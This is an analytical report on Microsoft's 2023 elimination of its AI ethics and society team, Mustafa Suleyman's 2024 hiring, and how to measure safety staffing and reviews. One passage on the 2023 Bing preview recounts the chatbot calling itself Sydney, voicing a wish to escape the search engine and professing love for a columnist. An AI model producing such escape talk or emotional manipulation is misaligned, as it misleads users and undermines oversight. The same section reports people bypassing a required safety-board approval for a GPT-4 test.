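# Microsoft's 2023 ethics team layoffs, Mustafa Suleyman's 2024 arrival, and whether safety resourcing changed

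## The two events and what counts as a safety resource

Microsoft has had staff working on AI ethics and safety since about 2016. In March 2023 it eliminated one of the groups that did this work, the ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Six months earlier, Suleyman had published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and other new technologies.

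The ethics team that Microsoft laid off in 2023 and Mustafa Suleyman, who arrived in 2024, worked in different parts of the company and focused on different kinds of risk. His arrival therefore may not mean that Microsoft regretted dropping its ethicists. Neither event shows how many people, or how much money or computing power, went to safety work before and after.

### Timeline

- October 2022: Microsoft moved most of the ethics and society team to other parts of the company, which left about seven people.
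- 6 March 2023: Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team. The technology newsletter Platformer broke the story that month in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.
- July 2023: Microsoft agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. In the same year it founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most capable models, together with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
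- March 2024: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced Suleyman's appointment in a message to employees, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*.
- May 2024: Microsoft published its first annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024).
- 6 November 2025: Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a group inside Microsoft AI that builds the company's own models.
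- August 2026: Ali Farhadi, by then the leader of that team, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency in an interview with Foley (2026), *Microsoft 2.5*.
- 14 September 2026: Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for how its models should behave.
- 15 October 2026: Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. The claim rests on Microsoft's internal tests and reached the public through Business Insider, whose account Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* relayed.
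- November 2026: Suleyman wrote that he would call on everyone to stop AI development if consciousness started to emerge in training, as Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* reported.

### Who did safety work at Microsoft in early 2023

Microsoft (2021) said it organized its responsible AI work as a hub with spokes, a model it had already used for privacy, security and accessibility. In its description, the hub consisted of an advisory committee called Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering group. The spokes were employees in engineering and sales teams, known as Responsible AI Champs, who spotted problems and passed them on. The description does not include two other groups that did safety work, the AI red team and the ethics and society team.

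The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in 2019, wrote and maintained the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which went into a second version in 2022. The office's head, Natasha Crampton, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that she reported to Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Her office also organised training, worked on public policy and ran the Sensitive Uses reviews. Employees must submit a project for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office had processed more than 200 such cases by January 2021. By the time of the 2024 transparency report it had received over 900, including 300 in 2023.

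Microsoft has given more than one account of whom the office reports to. Crampton named Smith, but Microsoft's later, undated article *Responsible AI* placed the office under the board of directors. Crampton was probably describing management, and the article oversight. The 2024 report assigns oversight of the responsible AI programme to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, and its governance chart runs from the board through a Responsible AI Council to the office.

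Aether is older than the office and helped set it up. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who has chaired the committee, founded it with Smith in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on his website. Microsoft's chronology gives 2017, and Horvitz's page also lists 2017 as the committee's first year, so most likely the decision to create it came in 2016 and its work began the next year. Aether drew specialists from across the company into working groups on particular subjects. It created the Sensitive Uses process and ran it until the office took over, then continued to advise senior leadership, the office and the engineering teams. It also organised Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spent weeks or months examining a new technology before release. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and GPT-4 both went through one.

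The engineering group was called Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, or RAISE. It built tools and systems that let product teams follow the rules without working everything out by hand. Microsoft's 2021 account gives neither a founding date for RAISE nor the executive above it. In May 2023, Crampton listed the bodies on the Responsible AI Council, naming Aether and her own office but describing the rest only as "engineering teams." It is therefore uncertain how much of RAISE existed under that name in early 2023. Comparable work continued, and Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, now leads a team that builds tests and controls for use across the company, according to Microsoft's profile *Sarah Bird*. The profile does not present her team as RAISE's successor.

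Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and calls it the first in the industry. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find faults before outsiders do. Microsoft's team began with security and later took on harms that need no attacker, such as a model producing stereotypes. It tests both models on their own and finished applications, which add filters and instructions. For applications that Microsoft considers high-risk, the testers must be independent of the product team. The company's 2024 governance chart doesn't show the red team separately, so its reporting line is harder to establish than Crampton's.

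The ethics and society team worked closest to the products. *Mira Lane*, a biographical page at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, places the team in Microsoft's Cloud+AI division and lists Lane as its director. By late 2022, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, oversaw it. In *The Ethics Team* (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2020), Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, said her group would join colleagues who had spent months on a product and ask them to list every way it could hurt people. A former member told Platformer that product staff often read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and could not tell how they applied to them, and that the team's job was to show them and to write rules where none existed.

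Crampton's office answered to the president, outside the product organisation, while the ethics and society team answered to an executive whose main job was to ship AI products. An executive in Montgomery's place could therefore reorganise the team without changing the hub that Microsoft had described in public. That hub still existed after March 2023, and Platformer counted three remaining groups.

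### The share of the work done at OpenAI

None of these groups was in charge of training the models that mattered most to Microsoft's products. Those came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $11 billion, Platformer reported in March 2023. OpenAI decided what went into a model's training and how to shape its behaviour. Microsoft tested the resulting model and built filters, instructions and monitoring around it.

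The testing could be substantial. Alice Chambers, writing for the trade magazine Technology Record, quoted Crampton on a new model that arrived from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, very likely the early GPT-4 that Aether studied. Microsoft at once assembled testers to probe the raw model's capabilities and limits, and used their findings to plan safeguards. But OpenAI had built the model, and two of the three foundations for safe deployment that Microsoft named in the 2024 report were also OpenAI's. These were its research on alignment, which means making a model's goals and behaviour match what people want, and its preparedness framework, a policy on severe risks. The third was Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

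The arrangement continued after Suleyman arrived. When Nadella announced the hire, he told employees that Microsoft would keep building products on OpenAI's models and computing infrastructure for OpenAI's plans. The arrangement changed later, when Microsoft began training its own models. That change complicates any count of safety staff, because a company that starts training its own frontier models has to hire for work its supplier used to do.

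### Responsible AI and frontier safety

Microsoft uses "responsible AI" for the steps it takes to make its systems uphold six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In practice the term covers harms a product can do to its users or third parties. A typical case is Custom Neural Voice, which produces synthetic speech in a particular person's voice and could be used by an impostor to deceive listeners. After a review under the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) limited which customers could use the service, defined acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks that the speaker was actively taking part.

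Frontier safety concerns severe risks from the most capable models: help with building biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. The danger comes from what the model can do, so restricting who can buy it only partly addresses the risk. Suleyman's warnings mostly concern risks of this kind. According to Business Today, in his November 2026 post he described digital minds more capable than all of humanity and expert at persuasion and deception, which might harm people simply by competing with them for energy and materials.

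The ethics and society team worked on responsible AI. Its last projects dealt with the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft products, including an image generator that could copy living artists. Eliminating the team took people away from responsible AI, while anything Suleyman added would most naturally show up in frontier safety. A company could strengthen frontier safety and cut back responsible AI in the same year, and a single total for safety resources would hide both changes.

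The two overlap. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the AI red team, told Susanna Ray of Microsoft's news site that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin", and his team does work in all three. The 2024 report is largely about product harms, but it also promised outside testing of highly capable models for biosecurity and cybersecurity dangers. Still, by Microsoft's own descriptions, none of the five groups of early 2023 had frontier safety as its main job.

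### Measuring safety allocation

Safety allocation means the people, money, computing power and decision authority that a company gives to safety work. The first three are quantities. Call the amount of one of them *S*, and call the company's total AI effort in the same unit *T*. Then *S* is the absolute allocation and *S/T* is the share. If *S* changes from *S₀* to *S₁* while *T* changes from *T₀* to *T₁*, the share rises only when

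*S₁/S₀ > T₁/T₀*,

that is, when safety work grows by a larger factor than AI work as a whole.

The number of safety staff and their share of all AI staff can move in opposite directions. A hypothetical company with 300 safety staff among 10,000 people working on AI has a share of 3 per cent. If it grows to 360 safety staff and 20,000 AI staff, it has a fifth more safety staff, but their share falls to 1.8 per cent. If it instead shrinks to 200 safety staff and 5,000 AI staff, it loses a third of its safety staff, but their share rises to 4 per cent. Which measure matters more depends on the risk. Some safety work, such as writing a company-wide rule, takes about the same effort however many products follow it, so the number of staff is the better guide. Reviews and red-team exercises increase with the number of launches, which makes the share more useful for judging them.

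Microsoft has published figures for *S* measured in people. In May 2023 Crampton said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of another job. She gave no *T* to compare with these figures, and *S* itself depends on how one counts the people who split their time. Neither figure measures money or computing power, and a safety team may grow while the share of processors available for its experiments falls.

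OpenAI's role makes it hard to decide what to count in both quantities. If Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counts towards *T*, then a proportionate share of OpenAI's safety work ought to count towards *S*. If both are left out, *S* will rise when Microsoft begins to train frontier models itself, even if each model gets no more safety work than OpenAI used to give it. A rise in safety hiring after November 2025 would therefore not by itself show that each model gets more safety work.

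Headcount does not measure who has the authority to make decisions. According to Microsoft's training material on AI governance, the Senior Leadership Team, the executives around Nadella, has the final word on the most sensitive cases, and Aether advises. The Champs, who numbered over 140 by the end of 2023, serve "in addition to their full-time roles", and their task is to inform decision-makers, not police them. Appointing another Champ can therefore increase the number of people with responsible AI duties without adding anyone who can hold up a launch. Conversely, a handful of reviewers in the Sensitive Uses process led Microsoft to turn down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

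The dispute over the 2023 cut involved the same distinction. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, said that the company's ethics effort was probably not stable in the long term without a central team. Microsoft replied that it had expanded the Office of Responsible AI and increased the number of people in its product teams who worked on its AI principles. They could both be right, because Bryson was talking about where the staff sit and Microsoft about how many there are. Judging how much authority the staff have requires other evidence, such as who may delay a release, whom that person answers to, and whether anyone has used that power when a launch was at stake.

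## How the ethics and society team was cut and then eliminated

The ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members. Microsoft cut it to about seven when it reorganised its AI staff in October 2022, then laid off the rest on 6 March 2023. How much safety work the company lost depends more on what happened to the larger group it moved in October than on the March layoffs.

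### What the team did

The team belonged to Cognition, the group that researched and built Microsoft's AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, a 2023 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Responsible innovation*, an article on Microsoft's design site, the team's leader listed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists among its staff. The leader wrote that traditional design schools do not teach ethics and that people often don't consider it a design problem. The team treated ethics as a design problem and gave product staff exercises to work through during development.

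Microsoft published three of these exercises together as a toolkit. One of them, Judgment Call, is a card game in which each player writes a review of a product as someone it affects. For software that screens job applicants, one player might write as the recruiter and another as a candidate whom the software rejected because of a gap in her employment. The reviews give the players concrete complaints to discuss. The team's leader thought that people naturally avoid conflict and that a game makes it easier to raise difficult subjects.

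Harms Modeling adapts a practice from computer security, in which engineers map the points where an attacker could get into a system. Product staff go through categories of harm, such as physical or psychological injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights and damage to democratic institutions, and rate each possible harm by its severity, scale, probability and frequency. In the exercise called Community Jury, the product team brings in people who would have to live with the technology to question the product's experts. A neutral moderator leads the discussion, which should last at least an hour and a half. Engineers, designers and project managers are supposed to attend so that they hear the objections directly.

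These exercises help people find problems but do not oblige anyone to fix them. They can also narrow a discussion, since people tend to look for the kinds of harm listed in the exercise. Microsoft had put the toolkit online, so it remained usable after the team had gone, but it could not replace the staff who persuaded busy product teams to use it, adapted it to particular products and followed up on the results.

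### The October 2022 reorganisation

John Montgomery, who oversaw the team, explained the reorganisation to its members in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said pressure from Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that would follow, to customers fast. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

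One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about Microsoft's effect on society and that the negative effects so far had been significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same and the employee did not have his view of them. When staff asked whether the team was finished, he said it was not going away but "evolving". He said more of the effort would go into the individual product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities to them.

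Montgomery's reason does not fully support his description of the result. Pressure to ship quickly is a reason to move people to the teams shipping products, but it does not require them to keep doing ethics work there. If the aim was to spread the team's expertise, one would expect a list of the product teams that would receive it and the people who would keep doing the work. Platformer reported no such list from the meeting, though Montgomery may have given one elsewhere.

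The recording is the best public evidence of Microsoft's motive because Montgomery was talking to his own staff, not to the press. But it is only his account of what Nadella and Scott wanted, and it does not show that either of them asked him to shrink this team. They may have asked him to move quickly and left him to decide where to get the staff.

Microsoft transferred most of the members. Those who stayed said afterwards that there were too few of them to carry out their plans easily.

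### The Bing Image Creator memo

Bing Image Creator, one of the earliest Microsoft products to use OpenAI's technology, generates pictures from written descriptions with DALL-E. Microsoft launched it in a few countries in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation.

In a memo about the tool that year, the team had reported that in testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team expected artists to complain and the public to side with the artists, and argued that Microsoft should deal with the problem before it damaged the company's brand. It also objected to a change in OpenAI's terms of service that gave users full ownership of the images they created. If a generator reproduces someone's work mathematically, the team wrote, it is "ethically suspect"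 to suggest that the person who typed the prompt owns the result. The team also thought it likely that few artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data.

An ethics team that warns of damage to the brand is probably trying to persuade the managers who make the final decision. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* reports that members of the ethics and society team told Platformer they generally tried to support product development, and that former members said other teams often did not listen to their feedback.

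Platformer reported that the researchers proposed several remedies, including blocking prompts that contained the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale whenever someone searched for the artist's name. Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither of these before it launched the tool in the test countries. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

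The two accounts are compatible. The employees meant two particular remedies, and Microsoft did not say which changes it had made, so it could have adopted something weaker or different. Either a record of the changes or a test from October 2022 showing what the tool did with a living artist's name would settle how much the memo achieved. Without either, the memo shows that the team could identify a problem early and get some response, but not that it could get the response it asked for. The team's concerns about training data soon reached the courts in a case against another company. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for allegedly using more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission.

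### The layoff of March 2023

On 6 March 2023, the remaining members were told to join a video call at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call, they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Platformer reported the elimination on 13 March.

Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* recounted that the layoff was part of a much larger cut, announced in January, of about 10,000 jobs, or roughly 5 per cent of Microsoft's workforce. An even 5 per cent cut would have taken, on average, less than half a job from a team of seven, but this team lost all seven. The general layoffs explain why Microsoft was looking for savings that winter, but not why it closed this team and kept others. Meyer pointed out that roles a company can call redundant are an obvious target in a round of layoffs, and by moving most of the team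 in October Microsoft had made the remaining roles easier to describe that way.

The October transfers matter more to the amount of work lost. Suppose that the team still had 30 members just before the reorganisation and that Microsoft moved 23 of them. Let *f* be the average fraction of their time that the 23 went on spending on the same kind of work. The effort remaining, in full-time posts, was then

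*7 + 23f* after October, and *23f* after March.

If all 23 reassigned employees kept doing ethics work full time in their new teams, Microsoft had lost only seven posts by the end of March. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, the equivalent of fewer than six of the original 30 posts remained. If they all moved to ordinary product work, none remained. The loss was therefore between 7 and 30 posts, and the layoff that made the news accounts for only seven of them.

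Even 23 is an upper estimate, because the figure of 30 dates from 2020 and some members may have left voluntarily before the reorganisation. Platformer did not give the team's size at that point, and nobody outside Microsoft knows *f*.

Microsoft responded that it had more people working on its AI principles than six years earlier. It told Meyer that its investment had grown too, which at times had meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective". Both statements can be true without contradicting the former employees. In early 2017, Microsoft had barely begun this work and the Office of Responsible AI did not exist, so almost any later headcount would be higher, even one that had fallen sharply in the six months before March 2023.

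### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

In the same months, Microsoft was releasing the products that Montgomery had described as urgent. In February 2023 it opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2023) reported that when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried the chatbot at length, it generated messages that gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape from the search engine and declared love for him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the problems arose in long ones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

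Microsoft said in a blog post on 15 February that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* quoted the post and pointed to earlier warnings. Microsoft had tested a version of the chatbot on the public in India, where users had complained about similar behaviour by November 2022. Their complaints were still online when the preview opened. OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dixit (2023) summarised in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI's staff thought it risky to release a chatbot so early on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released.

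Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing at Microsoft, defended early release, telling Axios that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that it had to be tested with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark. The ethics and society team's exercises took the opposite approach, with staff trying to imagine harms before any user saw the product. Mehdi had a point, since nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will type into a chatbot, but his argument is weaker when an earlier public test has already revealed the fault.

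Microsoft also had commercial reasons to hurry. It told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Platformer reported that by early March Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch.

In a document for the British government, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI to review OpenAI's models before release. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model must go to the board before its first release or its use in further products. Microsoft wrote that they had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

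According to several accounts, Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The fullest is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker on 7 April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of it, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were using. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

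Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave a similar account in a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, also covers a related complaint by OpenAI's directors. Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

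Microsoft's account of its chat tests in India changed over time. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had used the lessons for the new Bing. This did not explain which model users had been talking to when they complained in November 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said some staff believed Microsoft had put an inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

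The test itself is therefore no longer in dispute. The evidence that the board did not approve it comes from OpenAI insiders who spoke to reporters and from documents the reporters saw. The accounts agree, but some may come from the same few people. Microsoft's statement to the British government does not contradict them, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 for general release without having approved an earlier trial in one country.

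Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026 that Altman had once wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury…*, 2026). Her testimony concerns Altman's conduct, not Microsoft's. The jury found for OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict is little evidence of how OpenAI handled safety reviews.

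The layoff of 6 March cannot have caused either episode, because both came before it. The October reorganisation could have contributed to the troubled launch in February, since it left the team with seven people to cover every product that used OpenAI's models. But Platformer did not report that those seven had any part in reviewing the chatbot, and the joint board, not the ethics and society team, was responsible for reviewing GPT-4. The episodes are better evidence of the conditions Montgomery described. Managers were in a hurry and went ahead despite a warning from the model's developer and, by insiders' accounts, without an approval that company procedure required.

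### Lost capacity, relocated work or lost independence

The cut may have left Microsoft doing less of this work. Employees told Platformer that the company no longer had a dedicated team to tie its principles to product design, and one said the gap was in the user experience and the design of AI products as a whole. Duri Long, who studies how people interact with AI at Northwestern University, told Popular Science that dedicated ethics teams were vital and that the timing worried her because Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and other services. Microsoft has not published how the transferred staff spent their time (*f* in the calculation above), which one would need to know to confirm a loss of capacity. It also has not published how many products went through Judgment Call, Harms Modeling or something similar in the year before October 2022 and the year after March 2023,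 which would also help show whether capacity fell.

The former members, some of whom had just lost their jobs, spoke anonymously within days of the layoff. They could describe what the team had done but not yet how product teams would manage without it. No former member seems to have published a detailed account since, so it is unclear whether the colleagues who moved in October kept up the work.

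According to Microsoft, the work had moved into the product teams, and there is some independent support for this. In a case study of Microsoft, Santa Clara University described how members of the Cognition group met their managers twice a year to set goals and review performance, and agreed on a responsible AI goal suited to each person's role. Microsoft was extending the practice to other teams. Such a goal gives a product manager a reason to think about harm, because it is part of a regular performance review.

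However, this system was already running in the same group while the ethics and society team existed. Product staff had personal goals and could call on specialists to help meet them. After March 2023, by the employees' account, they still had the goals but no dedicated team to help. The system can therefore count as a replacement for the team only if Microsoft added something to it, such as specialist posts inside the product teams or time set aside for the exercises. A list of the transferred members' new posts would largely settle this. If most of them became ordinary designers and engineers on Bing or Office, the transfers mainly gave the product teams more staff rather than specialist ethics support.

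Microsoft could have lost independent judgement even if it kept doing the same amount of ethics work. A specialist inside a product team answers to a manager whose success depends on the launch. That specialist probably learns of problems sooner than an outsider would, and can fix small ones without a meeting. But if a fix would delay the launch, the specialist has to argue with the person who writes their performance review. A separate team can object as a group and in writing, as the ethics and society team did over Bing Image Creator. It can also compare products and notice faults that several share.

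Yet the ethics and society team was not very independent, since Montgomery was able to break it up. Employees say Microsoft did not adopt either of the two remedies they proposed for Bing Image Creator. Microsoft gave up a group that could object, but there is no public sign that the group could overrule anyone. A stronger central body might not have been enough. On paper, the Deployment Safety Board had the authority that the ethics team lacked, but insiders say Microsoft bypassed it for the test in India.

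Evidence on independence would have to come from particular decisions. The strongest evidence would be a case after March 2023 where someone inside a product team delayed a release over a possible harm, against the wishes of the team's manager, and the delay stood. Microsoft has made public its refusal to provide facial recognition to a California police department, but that decision came through the Sensitive Uses process, whose reviewers worked outside the product teams.

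## Counting Microsoft's responsible AI staff before and after 2024

Microsoft appears to have published the size of its responsible AI workforce only twice, for May 2023 and December 2023, both before Suleyman arrived in March 2024. The two figures are a usable baseline for judging his effect, but the company has since mostly counted other things, such as product reviews and red-team exercises.

### The two published headcounts

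The first figure is Crampton's total of nearly 350 people, 129 of them full time. She gave it on 1 May 2023 in the Microsoft post that explained the closure of the ethics and society team, seven weeks after Platformer reported the closure. She wrote that the total had grown since 2017 and that the company's leaders had committed to hiring more people, moving others to responsible AI full time and training staff across the company. She gave no earlier totals, so outsiders can't measure the growth before 2023.

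The second figure came a year later, in the first transparency report. Gizmodo reported that the responsible AI staff had grown from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6 per cent. Bloomberg Law, in *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), reported that more than half of the staff worked on responsible AI full time, and that the increase included existing employees as well as new hires.

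The growth figure of 16.6 per cent gives a closer estimate of the December total than "over 400". If Microsoft started from exactly 350, the total was 408. If "nearly 350" meant 344, the total was 401, and any lower starting point would leave it at 400 or below. The total was therefore probably between 401 and 408. The calculations below use 350 and 408.

Since more than half of the 408 people worked on responsible AI full time, Microsoft had at least 205 full-time staff, up from 129 in May. Full-time staff rose by at least 76 while the total rose by 58, so the number of people who combined responsible AI with another job must have fallen, from about 221 to 203 or fewer. At least 18 people left that group, either by going full time or by dropping out of the count. Crampton had said Microsoft would reassign people to full-time work, so many of them probably went full time.

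### Estimating full-time equivalents

A headcount treats someone who spends one day a week on responsible AI the same as someone who spends five. Let *N* be everyone in the count, *F* the full-time staff, and *p* the average fraction of working time that the others give to responsible AI. The effort in full-time equivalents is then

*F + p(N − F)*.

Microsoft has not published *p*, so the table shows what the two headcounts imply for several values of it. The December column assumes 205 full-time staff, the smallest possible number, so each figure there is a minimum.

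| Average time given by part-time contributors | May 2023 | December 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 205 | 59% |
| A quarter | 184 | 256 | 39% |
| A half | 240 | 307 | 28% |
| All of it | 350 | 408 | 17% |

The first and last rows are limits that no real company would reach. Crampton called responsible AI a "core part" of the other contributors' jobs, which suggests it takes a substantial share of their time, and between a quarter and a half seems reasonable. On that assumption, effort rose by roughly 30 to 40 per cent in 2023, compared with the published 16.6 per cent.

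The estimate assumes that *p* stayed the same. If part-time contributors gave half their time on average in May, total effort would have stayed flat only if that average had dropped to about a sixth of their time by December. This could have happened if Microsoft added many people with light duties and moved the most committed ones to full-time posts, but there is no published evidence that it did.

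The full-time equivalent of the 408 depends heavily on whether they include the Responsible AI Champs. If Microsoft counted all of the more than 140 Champs it had at the end of 2023, they made up about a third of the 408 and at least two thirds of the part-time contributors. If each Champ gave a tenth of their time and the other 63 part-time contributors gave half, the part-time average would be about 22 per cent, and the December effort would come to about 250 full-time equivalents.

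Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes the Champs in the "Responsible AI community", along with the Office of Responsible AI, the responsible AI engineers, Aether, Microsoft Research and the AI red team. The company may have used a narrower definition for its 2023 totals. Bloomberg Law and Gizmodo called the 400 a team, while AI Business, in *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report*, called them a community. "Community" is the better word because they worked in many departments under different managers.

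### The share of Microsoft's workforce

Microsoft employed about 221,000 people in mid-2023. The May headcount was 0.16 per cent of that total, or about one employee in 630, and the December headcount was 0.18 per cent of it, or about one in 540.

Total employment is a poor denominator because most Microsoft employees, including salespeople, support staff, data-centre technicians and game developers, do not build AI. Microsoft gained thousands of employees when it bought the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023, which lowered the share of responsible AI staff without changing how much attention any AI product received. Layoffs in the games business would raise the share, also without changing that attention.

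In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy used a better denominator, the data company glass.ai's estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. The group assumed that the 400 people were equivalent to 300 full-time posts and concluded that at most about 4 per cent of the AI workforce worked on responsibility. It called this a maximum because the AI workforce had presumably grown since March.

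The figure of 300 was a guess, however, and would mean that part-time contributors spend nearly half their time on responsible AI. Depending on how much time they actually spend, the 408 people would be between 2.9 and 5.7 per cent of the same AI workforce. The May headcount, which is closer in date to the glass.ai estimate, gives a range of 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. The group also did not explain how glass.ai decided who was an AI employee, and Microsoft has many borderline cases because it sells AI in most of its products.

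Whether the share rose during 2023 depends on how fast the AI workforce grew. If part-time contributors gave a quarter of their time, responsible AI effort grew by at least 39 per cent. The AI workforce would have had to grow from 7,133 to more than 9,900 to keep the share from rising. This is possible because Microsoft was hiring heavily for AI that year, but the company has not published the size of its AI workforce at the end of 2023.

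### What the totals conceal

The Center for AI Policy also objected to what the 400 people were doing. Microsoft's first transparency report described projects including AI tools for discoveries in the natural sciences, an Excel add-in that helped users assess AI-written code, and research on when programmers find code suggestions helpful. The group thought the last two were closer to market research than to safety research. That criticism is partly unfair, because people who trust wrong code can cause real damage, and Microsoft treats excessive reliance on AI as a risk. But the natural-science work is hard to defend as safety work on Microsoft's products.

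The objection matters more for frontier safety. The group searched the 40-page report for the words "catastrophe", "weapon", "virus" and "nuclear" and found none of them. Neither headcount separates frontier safety staff from the rest, so the rise from 350 to 408 doesn't show whether their number rose, fell or stayed the same.

Losing the ethics and society team would also have barely changed the totals. The seven people Microsoft laid off in March 2023 equalled 2 per cent of Crampton's total, and even the full team of 2020, with about 30 members, would have been less than 9 per cent. Crampton wrote that Microsoft had moved former members into user research and design teams. If responsible AI remained a core part of their jobs, they could have stayed in the count even if they did much less of the work. The totals grew in the year Microsoft closed this specialist team.

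Microsoft also chose when to publish its totals. It released the first while defending the closure, and the second showed a rise. The 2025 report describes the responsible AI community without giving its size, and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, has no staff total either. Microsoft's blog post about the 2026 report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), mentions a stronger community and thousands of engineers and product managers who received training, but gives no total. The closest figure in the 2026 report is the more than 80 employees from over 30 teams who helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard.

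Companies usually want people to know when their headcount is rising, so the omission is weak evidence that the number stopped rising. Microsoft may instead have left it out because the work is now spread more widely, with an accountable corporate vice president and a lead in each division as well as the Champs. That makes it harder to decide whom to count and makes a total less meaningful. Publishing only the number of full-time staff would avoid most of that difficulty.

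### Reviews, red-team operations and training

The 2025 and 2026 reports give more information on how much work passed through the system. The periods differ because Microsoft switched some measures from calendar years to July-to-June years.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI staff | nearly 350 (May), over 400 (December) | – | – |
| Sensitive Uses cases | 300 | about 370 (estimate) | over 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
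| Generative AI cases reviewed | – | over 1,300 | nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| AI red team operations | – | 67 | over 100 (2025) |
| Employees who completed the ethics course | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The estimate for 2024 comes from running totals. Microsoft had received over 900 Sensitive Uses cases by its first transparency report and over 1,900 by June 2026. If the first 900 cover the period to the end of 2023, about 1,000 followed in the next two and a half years. About 450 of those came in the last twelve months, which leaves 550 for the preceding eighteen months, or about 370 a year. The yearly number has risen by about half since 2023, with no obvious jump when Suleyman arrived.

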